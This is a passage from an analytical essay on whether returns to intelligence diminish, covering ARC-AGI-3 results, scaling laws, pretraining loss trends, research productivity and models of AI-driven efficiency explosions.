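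Some people reply that minds above humans in that range would have only more speed and memory. They argue that anyone who can carry out explicit procedures with pen and paper can in principle carry out any such procedure, and that no mind can be more general than that. But by this standard a person of well below average ability is as general as Einstein, and it still matters a great deal which of them works on a problem.

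### ARC-AGI-3

Evolution gives only indirect evidence about learning efficiency, so a direct test is valuable. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched one in March 2026. Before the launch, the foundation said in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that it hoped the test would allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test, a set of 135 small video games, 110 of which are hidden from the public. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games.

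Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model's score for a completed level is

(*human actions* / *model actions*)²

If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more in the average. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. A model gets some credit for being more efficient than people, but only up to 1.15 times the baseline, and its total for a game cannot exceed 100%.

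The foundation reports that humans can solve all the games, but a typical person would not necessarily finish every one, because the foundation kept any game that at least two of the ten testers completed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that panels of people also solved every task in the previous version, a set of static puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, but that the average test-taker scored 60%.

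At launch, the leading AI models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote at the time that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and paradigm-shifting innovation were still well out of reach. Eight months later, it verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100%, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%. A hypothetical model that completed every level would score about 70% if it used 19% more actions than the human baseline on each. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both of Astra's scores from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

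The choice of setup can greatly change a model's score. In the foundation's early tests, one specially built set of tools and instructions raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The designer of such a setup may supply knowledge that Chollet's formula would count as priors, so the standard score better measures what the model itself can learn. Even the standard score covers only part of his definition, because it counts actions within the game but not the relevant knowledge the model gained from its training. The games' designers tried to limit that knowledge by making the games unlike existing ones.

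The November results show that a machine can roughly match human efficiency at learning such games, at least with a setup adapted to the task. They cannot show how far a machine could exceed human efficiency, because the score is capped just above the human baseline. The foundation gives the example of an AI that finds a trick and completes a level in 2 actions where people need 20. The AI would be ten times as efficient on that level, and the cap keeps such a level from distorting the average. Testing Chollet's bound would require the raw action counts.

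They would also need to know how much improvement each level allows. If people need 20 actions when they first see a level, and a player who already knows the rules needs 12, no learner can reliably be more than about 1.7 times as efficient as people. The maximum may well be close to the human level in short, simple games, as Chollet would expect. But the designers chose games that people find manageable and that require only basic ideas about objects, space and physics, so human efficiency in these games is weak evidence about human efficiency at learning how proteins fold or how a disease spreads.

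### Equal efficiency, unequal experience

Even if Chollet is right that no machine will ever learn much more from an example than a smart person does, a machine could still learn from far more examples. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. Yudkowsky takes this as proof that the best human performance is not a limit on what is possible, and he is clearly right about skill. But AlphaGo Zero played almost five million games against itself, many more than any professional could play in a lifetime, so it probably learned much less efficiently than the people it surpassed.

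Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with more computing power. The table shows them beside the closest human substitutes.

| Advantage | What it adds at the same learning efficiency | Closest human substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Search engines and summaries |
| Fast processing | More thinking before a deadline | Larger teams |
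| Large working memory | Relating more items at once | Notes and diagrams |
| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer, even while running | None |
| Exact copying | Any number of fully trained experts | Years of teaching for each expert |
| Shared experience | Every copy learns from every other copy's cases | Journals and conferences |

The last two can multiply experience many times over. A radiologist who reads 10,000 scans a year will see 300,000 in a 30-year career. If a thousand copies of a system each read 1,000 scans a day, learn as much from each scan as she does and pool the results, they gain her whole career's experience about every seven hours. In that career she might see three cases of a disease that appears in one scan out of 100,000, while the copies would see ten a day. The extra cases would help most with rare signs, because those are the ones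 an experienced radiologist still has to learn.

This calculation assumes that hospitals have enough scans with confirmed diagnoses. Records of other doctors' decisions can also mislead a learner about causes, as in the antibiotics example. Running a thousand copies will not correct a blind spot that they all share.

Some of the advantages may reduce efficiency. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by N. Lawrence that people have to form compact, general ideas because they can take in and pass on information only slowly. A machine without that limit may never need such ideas. Towell similarly thinks that human abstraction comes from having a small working memory. If they are right, we cannot simply multiply human efficiency by a larger memory, because that memory could make the learner less efficient.

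Faster thinking has a different limit, because the rest of the world does not speed up with it. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, their field might progress about fifty times faster, since they would still have to wait for experiments to run on ordinary computers. A fiftyfold gain implies that about 2% of the original time was spent on things that faster thinking cannot shorten. In medicine that share is much larger. If half of a drug's development time is spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond, even infinitely fast thought would at most halve the total.

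### Whether people can get the same from tools

Chollet also argues that tools already give people most of these advantages. This is largely true of perfect recall and arithmetic, but much less true of combining many minds. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with help from four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine poorly when speech is the only connection between them. Smith agrees that groups are limited by what each member can understand and explain to the others.

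Towell's main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Every part of a protein can affect how the others fold, so Towell thinks nobody could solve the problem by considering a few parts at a time. Scientists with supercomputers had tried for decades without general success. He thinks AlphaFold succeeded because it considers all the interactions at once.

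Chollet could fairly answer that AlphaFold is itself a tool, which people built and trained on protein structures that other people had measured in laboratories. But if AI systems count as human tools, people with tools will match machines however intelligent the machines become, so the claim that they will match them is no reason to think that smarter machines would add little. If AI systems do not count, AlphaFold is an advantage that people could not get from their tools.

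Owning a tool is also different from having its abilities. Nobody can follow how AlphaFold predicts a particular protein's shape, but biochemists can check the shape in a laboratory. Towell expects much more trouble when general systems answer questions that have no such check, because people would have to trust the answers without understanding them.

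## Diminishing returns in learning from data

If machines can learn from far more examples than any person, it matters how much they learn from each additional one. Researchers have measured this much more precisely for language models than for people. They train models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the prediction loss, which measures how badly, on average, a model predicts the next piece of a text it was not trained on. As the models and data sets grow, the loss falls smoothly but ever more slowly.

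### Scaling laws

Researchers call the formulas for these curves scaling laws, and Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, counts them among the most important empirical findings in deep learning. A common version is

*loss* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the amount of training data. Researchers fit the other five numbers to their results. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and any loss above *E* is reducible loss.

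Suppose the floor is 1.7, the term for model size is 0.1 and the term for data is 0.2, so the loss is 2.0. An infinitely large model trained on the same data would still have a loss of 1.9. Developers therefore increase model size and data together, and Weng says that scaling laws are fundamentally about how to divide computing power between them.

The reducible loss also falls as a power of the total computing used, if developers divide that computing well. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, ten times as much computing leaves 79% of the reducible loss, and each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the computing required by 2^10, or 1,024. This is a measurable form of premise 2. But the formula doesn't show where humans are on the curve, so it doesn't support premise 3.

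If we knew the floor, we would know how much is left to gain, but the floor is hard to estimate. In September 2026 the AI company Magic published *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, which gives the losses of four of its models in bits per byte of text. Each model was trained with roughly ten times as much computing power as the one before.

| Model | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
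|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| Second | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| Third | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Fourth | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

On code, the three tenfold increases reduced the loss by 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008. On mathematical reasoning, the second increase reduced the loss slightly more than the first, so the gain does not always shrink with each step. On all three kinds of text, the third increase reduced the loss less than half as much as the second.

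If the first three results for code follow a power law exactly, the floor is about 0.10, and roughly half of the third model's loss is still reducible. If the last three do instead, the floor is about 0.19, and the fourth model is within 3% of it. One disappointing training run, or a last step somewhat smaller than tenfold, could explain the difference. So even with careful measurements, we can't tell from a curve like this whether a model has nearly finished learning or is only about halfway.

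A fitted floor also applies only to one way of building and training models. A new kind of model might get below it, just as someone who knows the seed can get below the floor other learners face on the generator string.

### Common patterns first

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the shape of the curve. It assumes that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which is a pattern that the network either has or hasn't learned. The network learns the most frequently used patterns first, and a pattern's frequency of use falls as a power of its rank.

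The scaling law follows from these assumptions. If every pattern reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it applies, a network that has learned the first *n* patterns has a reducible loss proportional to the combined frequency of the rest. If the frequency of pattern *k* is proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α), that sum is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. So if a network twice as large can hold twice as many patterns, reducible loss falls as a power of network size.

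If frequencies are proportional to 1/*k*², learning the first 10 patterns removes about 94% of the reducible loss. Learning the next 90 removes about 5 percentage points more, and learning all the rest could remove only another 0.6%. If frequencies fall more slowly, for example as 1/*k*^1.1, later patterns account for a much larger share of the loss.

| Patterns learned | Loss removed, frequencies as 1/*k*² | Loss removed, frequencies as 1/*k*^1.1 |
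|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 94.2% | 25.3% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 40.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.94% | 52.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99994% | 76.3% |

Premise 2 is true in both cases, because each new pattern helps less than the one before. But premise 3 depends on how fast the frequencies fall. In the first case, a learner with 100 patterns has almost nothing left to gain. In the second, a learner with a million patterns still has nearly a quarter of the reducible loss left to remove. Slow progress can therefore mean that much is left to learn. The exponents that researchers fit to language models are usually well below 1, which makes language more like the second case.

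### Tests of the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on artificial data made up of many small puzzles. Each input specified a puzzle and gave a string of bits, and the network had to work out whether certain bits contained an odd or an even number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some appeared much more often than others. The network learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, but at different times, so its average loss fell smoothly along the predicted curve.

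Real text doesn't come with a list of its patterns, so the researchers had to look for them. They grouped a language model's predictions by how each would change the model's parameters during training, assuming that predictions which push the parameters in similar directions probably rely on the same skill. In one group, the model was continuing a numbered sequence, and in another, it was starting a new line once the text had reached its usual width. The researchers tentatively report that the frequencies of such groups roughly follow the power law implied by the model's scaling curve. This is much weaker evidence than the puzzles provide, because the frequencies depend on how the method divides predictions into skills.

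Later work has kept the idea of separate skills but questioned how fast networks learn them. In the quantization model, the time a network needs to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's frequency. If the *k*th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*², the hundredth takes 10,000 times as long to learn as the first. Ten times as much training then yields only about 3.2 times as many patterns and reduces the reducible loss to 32% of its previous value. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts the effect of network size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training.

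The same paper proposes a Domino model, in which a network starts to learn one skill when it finishes another. Ten times as much training then yields ten times as many patterns and leaves only 10% of the reducible loss. This prediction seems to fit published results better. However, if frequencies fall as 1/*k*, both models predict a scaling exponent of zero, which is clearly wrong. A third model in the paper, the Geometry model, gives more realistic exponents in that case.

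The power law could also have a different origin. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) proposes that a network has to get over a barrier to learn something new, and that high barriers are exponentially rarer than low ones. The time to get over a barrier grows so quickly with its height that the waiting times follow a power law, without any assumption about how often the network uses each pattern. The network still tends to learn more useful patterns first. But if this account is right, a power law in the loss is not by itself evidence that the remaining patterns are rare.

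Rare patterns may still be valuable, because the number of bits a pattern saves is a poor guide to its practical value. If the *k*th most common pattern applies with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*², the hundredth applies 10,000 times less often than the first. Learning it would hardly change the loss, even if it revealed an early cancer.

### How small errors add up

Errors compound in long tasks, as with the treatment that depended on ten correct scan readings. This is another reason why shrinking gains in loss need not mean shrinking gains in ability. The table shows this compounding for tasks that fail at the first mistake, assuming mistakes are independent.

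| Error per step | Success on a 1,000-step task | Longest task with at least about a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 90% | 6,931 steps |
| 0.001% | 99% | 69,314 steps |

Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises accuracy per step by less than one percentage point, but it raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error from about 1 in 23,000 to more than 1 in 3. The next tenfold cut raises that chance by 54 percentage points, and the one after that by less than 9. Returns on any given task therefore rise and then fall, while the length of the longest feasible task keeps growing tenfold with each tenfold cut in error.

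This arithmetic shows the value of lower error but not how hard it is to achieve. If the error rate fell with computing power at the exponent of 0.1 used earlier, each tenfold cut would take ten billion times as much computing. Someone could accept every figure in the table and still expect machines' error rates to stay close to 1% for a long time.

There are much easier ways to reduce errors, though. A system that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten has the same 37% chance of success as one that makes mistakes on 0.1%. Catching mistakes works well in programming, where the system can run its code, and less well where mistakes only show up much later. Mistakes also tend to cluster in the difficult parts of a task. When they do, a system with a 1% average error rate would finish more tasks than the table suggests, and cutting the error rate would help less.

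Estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fit the idea that the length of tasks these models can complete can grow quickly. METR measures the length of a programming task by how long it takes a person. It estimates that GPT-3.5 could complete tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 tasks of 4 minutes, GPT-5 tasks of 3 hours in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours in February 2026. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model.

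These tasks are also better defined than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from Ramez Naam's newsletter, compares forecasts based on such tests with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Compounding can therefore produce large gains on well-defined tasks without equally large gains in a workplace.

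### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, directly compares loss and ability. The figures are for OpenAI's base models, which have only been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company tested them on some of its own code that it had kept out of training.

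| Loss | Model | Ability, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A later model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

These losses look closer together than the models' abilities do. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the model at 0.76. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, but the important results started only when it upgraded to that model. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss.

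Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor, but predicts that "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence". (Perplexity is another way to express the loss.) This is plausible because the patterns left at that stage may be rare and difficult, and a small cut in errors can make much longer tasks possible. But some of the remaining loss may come from trivia, such as one programmer's preferred variable names.

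OpenAI's record can't settle the question yet. The largest gain in ability came with the largest drop in loss, from 0.91 to 0.76, which is almost twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Nobody knows how close these models are to the floor, which Pachocki lists among the weaknesses of the measure. That drop removed nearly half of GPT-4's reducible loss if the floor is 0.60, but about a quarter if the floor is 0.30.

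Pachocki also acknowledges that the loss does not correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't directly measure accuracy either. Suppose one model always gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 51%. It is right every time, but its average surprise is 0.97 bits. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 10% on the tenth. Its average surprise is only 0.35 bits, even though it gets a tenth of the questions wrong.

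Comparing companies is also difficult because they use different training data and tests. Even for OpenAI's own GPT-2 and GPT-3, Pachocki considers code prediction a poor guide to general ability, given what the company trained them on.

### Gains that loss does not record

The most serious weakness on Pachocki's list is that the loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. For example, step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error.

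Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives more of the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
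|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o1 and o3, which had much more training in reasoning. Loss still matters when the later training is similar. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither had that reasoning training.

These figures help explain a misleading pause in scaling. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and the models of late 2025, many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and journalists declared scaling dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two other reasons for the pause, both temporary. Companies did not have enough chips to keep making models a hundred times larger, and they had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. According to Epoch AI,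 GPT-5 even used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5 did. The flat loss over those years was therefore a poor guide to how much more capable models could become.

### The acceleration of 2026

The flat stretch ended in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses OpenAI had published for 13 models, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Before February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

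Under a scaling law, improvement should slow if resources keep growing at the same percentage rate. But because the law relates loss to resources rather than time, loss can fall faster if developers suddenly use much more computing power or find better ways to use it. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The acceleration is strong evidence that prediction had not stopped improving by 2025, but it does not show that each further improvement now takes fewer resources.

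Better methods can change the curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, a combined gain of roughly 44-fold if the two effects multiply. With an exponent of 0.1, that much more effective computing would remove about a third of the reducible loss. The experiments used far less computing than leading models do, so the figures may not apply at the frontier. Patel and Han also judged models by test scores rather than loss, because the training data varied. Still, the results suggest that people who look only at the cost of enlarging one fixed kind of model will underestimate progress.

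The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of how the company measured the loss. OpenAI says the set of code it used is small, and only a few of the 13 models fall after the bend.

A change in tokens, the chunks of text that models read, could also distort OpenAI's graph. OpenAI switched to a different set of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A longer token contains more information, so it is harder to predict. For example, a loss of 0.25 per character is 0.90 per token when tokens average 3.6 characters, but 1.00 per token when they average 4. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its graph may hide some of the progress between those two models and make the years before 2026 look too flat. But the change would not explain the steep fall since February if all the recent models use the same tokens. Measuring loss per byte, as Magic does, avoids the problem.

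### Ability and the logarithm of resources

Some people accept that machines will become much more able than humans but expect this to be slow and expensive. They think ability grows only with the logarithm of resources, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same amount of ability but is harder to afford than the last.

Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by Forethought, describes this pattern for the computing power that models use while answering questions. When models get more time to reason or more attempts at each problem, their scores often rise in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power, at least between about 20% and 80%. If every tenfold increase adds 20 points, going from 20% to 80% takes 1,000 times as much computing, and the last 20 points account for nine tenths of the final amount. The curve has to flatten near the top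 because no score can exceed 100%, so flattening there is little evidence that ability has a limit.

The trend over time looks similar. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen at a constant rate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Over this period, developers' resources grew by a large factor every year. If resources had grown by only a fixed amount each year, a logarithmic relationship between resources and scores would have produced shrinking gains.

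One advocate of this view estimates that a tenfold increase in effective computing, which counts better methods as well as more hardware, adds roughly 50 IQ points, though the figure could be from 25 to 100. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then take 18 tenfold increases. The advocate thinks better processors could supply about five before reaching a physical limit on heat, and better methods might supply five more. The other eight would have to come mostly from more energy and materials. On these assumptions, machines in the early 2030s might have IQs of 300 to 500, but reaching 1,000 would take decades even if the recent pace continued.

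The weakest part of this argument is the scale. The Capabilities Index assumes a particular S-shaped relationship between a model's ability and its score on each test, and this assumption largely determines how far apart two models are on the index. METR's estimates of task length put many of the same models in a similar order, but they rise exponentially over time, while the index rises in a straight line. Neither is obviously the true measure of ability. A company that pays for completed work may care more about the length of the tasks a model can finish than about points on an index, even though each additional point becomes more expensive.

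Logarithmic growth also has no ceiling near the human level, and its returns to resources diminish at every level of ability. Fifty IQ points is a big difference among people. Only about one person in 2,300 scores 150 or more, and the owner of a machine at that level could run as many copies as they could afford. It is much less clear what another 50 points would add beyond the human range, because IQ scores rank people against one another and there is nobody to compare with a machine at 300.

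## Diminishing returns in the search for new ideas

Language models learn from existing text, while science and technology depend on new ideas, but in both the easy finds tend to go first. People can discover an idea only once, so later researchers have to look for harder ones. Economists call this the fishing-out effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives an example from AI research, where developers made an easy but unrepeatable gain by removing duplicated text from their training data.

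### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure the effect by splitting growth into two factors:

*growth rate* = *number of researchers* × *research productivity*

If 100 researchers improve a product by 5% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 to achieve the same 5%, research productivity has halved. The economists estimate the number of researchers from research spending, adjusted for pay.

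Their best-known case is the computer chip. For decades, chip makers doubled the density of components about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, or by half roughly every ten years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite the same research for agriculture and drug development, where steady progress has also taken much more labour.

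One objection is that a constant growth rate is an odd baseline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips some 33 million times as dense. The next doubling would add 33 million times as much density as the first one did. If it takes 18 times as many researchers, productivity measured as density added per researcher has risen nearly two million-fold.

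*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the same problem in chess. Programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether returns diminish can therefore depend on the scale, and neither scale measures how much people benefit. The Register's conclusion that each chip researcher now generates 18 times less economic value doesn't follow, because a doubling may be worth far more now that billions of people use computers.

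Crowding may also explain some of the fall, because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that doubling the number of researchers raises their joint output by only 68%. On that assumption, 18 times as many researchers produce less than nine times as much, so further progress on chips would have become about nine times harder, rather than 18 times.

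Following one product for decades also leaves out the ideas that create new products. Figures for the whole economy partly answer this objection. Bloom and colleagues estimate that total research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, a figure *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adopts. At that rate, research effort doubles about every 16 years. Yet productivity growth fluctuated only slightly while the number of researchers multiplied, as Conversable Economist (2020) notes.

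There is therefore good evidence for half of premise 2, that later finds take more effort. The same evidence gives little support to premise 3, because chip makers kept finding doublings long after the easy ones had gone.

### The fishing-out effect in an equation

Charles Jones, a co-author of the study, had proposed a growth equation in 1995 that includes both crowding and fishing-out. In Ord's notation it is

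*Ȧ* = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *Ȧ* is how much it rises per year, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant that sets their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a lower value means more crowding. The exponent β is above 0, and a higher value means a stronger fishing-out effect.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology as a whole. With these values, the growth rate from a fixed number of researchers falls to about 19% of what it was each time technology doubles, so keeping growth constant takes about nine times as many researchers per doubling. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

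Even a fishing-out effect this strong allows rapid progress if the research workforce grows fast enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade in which AI multiplies the effective number of researchers by five every year. By the end of that decade, technology would reach about 50 times its starting level, a gain that would otherwise take more than 300 years.

### When AI does the research

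AI research has a feedback loop that most research lacks, because its results can enlarge its own workforce. Suppose AI systems do all the work, and *A* measures how efficiently they use computing power. If developers have a fixed amount of computing power *C*, the amount of AI labour is *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

*Ȧ* = *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Each improvement now makes the next one harder to find but also supplies more labour to look for it. Growth speeds up if the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1, because the extra labour outweighs the added difficulty, and slows down if it is below 1.

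The table shows how long each successive doubling of efficiency would take if the first took a year and λ were 0.75. The middle column uses the value of β that makes the exponent exactly 1.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 (exponent 1.25) | β = 0.75 (exponent 1) | β = 2.4 (exponent −0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 1 year |
| Second | 10.1 months | 12 months | 3.1 years |
| Third | 8.5 months | 12 months | 9.8 years |
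| Fifth | 6 months | 12 months | 97 years |
| Tenth | 2.5 months | 12 months | about 29,500 years |

With an exponent of 1.25, each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before, and the equation gives infinitely many doublings in about 6.3 years. Nobody expects that to happen, so the equation must stop holding before then. With an exponent of −0.65, each doubling takes more than three times as long as the last, and the feedback loop soon makes little difference.

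The systems in this model become cheaper to run but don't have to become more intelligent, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion. He suggests that it may be a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. An efficiency explosion could greatly accelerate research even if no AI ever became a better researcher than the best humans.

### Estimates for AI research

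The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1, and researchers usually estimate this ratio. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. For technology as a whole, the values above give 0.31. Estimates for AI software are much higher. These are the ones Tadepalli compares:

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
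| Language models (earlier estimate) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (another estimate) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so the data can't show whether AI research would speed up or slow down. Chan and colleagues rely on the estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress.

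Past progress may be a poor guide to what researchers could do with a fixed amount of computing power. Tadepalli's figure compares growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in staff at AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. But the companies' supply of chips also grew, and they use most of their research computing for experiments. If some of the progress came from the additional chips, the ratio for researchers alone is lower.

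Tadepalli also objects that the standard equation treats labour as if enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model splits research into tasks and adds a second condition, that AI must take over new kinds of task quickly enough to prevent the tasks only humans can do from holding up the rest.

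To estimate how fast this is happening, Tadepalli combines METR's measurements of task length with data on how long different tasks take people. This condition is met by any value above 1. The central estimate is 3.45, but the range is 0.60 to 8.22. In simulations that varied all the uncertain figures, AI research met both conditions 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because the simulations reflect only the spread of published evidence.

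In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine how strong the feedback already is. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models had gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. However, they also think the gain per point is rising.

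The share of work that AI does is growing fast. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. An estimate from when AI mostly assisted people may soon be out of date.

### Growth that stops early

We could not infer from a ratio above 1 today how far the growth would go. Ord describes several ceilings, and only the highest is a limit on intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and neural networks, even at their best, may be far from the best way to use that chip. Training data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills. Growth could also stall before any of these limits because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. A plateau in AI progress would therefore not by itself confirm premise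 3.

Cunningham and colleagues show how a spurt of progress can end even sooner. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a thousand times more efficient cuts the total by just under half, so training becomes only about twice as efficient overall. Some steps also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

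Each round of the feedback loop also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. In the fast column of the table, the tenth doubling takes only two and a half months, so by then the acceleration would have to rely on improvements that don't need a full new training run. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can shorten the loop without limit. If they can't, but each round still improves the system by the same proportion, growth settles into a steady exponential and later levels off. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect frictions to turn such growth into an S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows when those frictions would become significant in AI research.

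### Ideas as combinations

Jones's equation assumes that ideas get harder to find at a constant rate, but it doesn't explain why. The simplest explanation is that there is a fixed stock of ideas, like fish in a pond. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) explores another possibility, that new ideas are combinations of existing ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press.

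In the model, each combination is a recipe whose quality is a random draw, and people use only the best recipe found so far. Most combinations are useless. When the economist Paul Romer presented the huge number of possible combinations, his colleague George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream".

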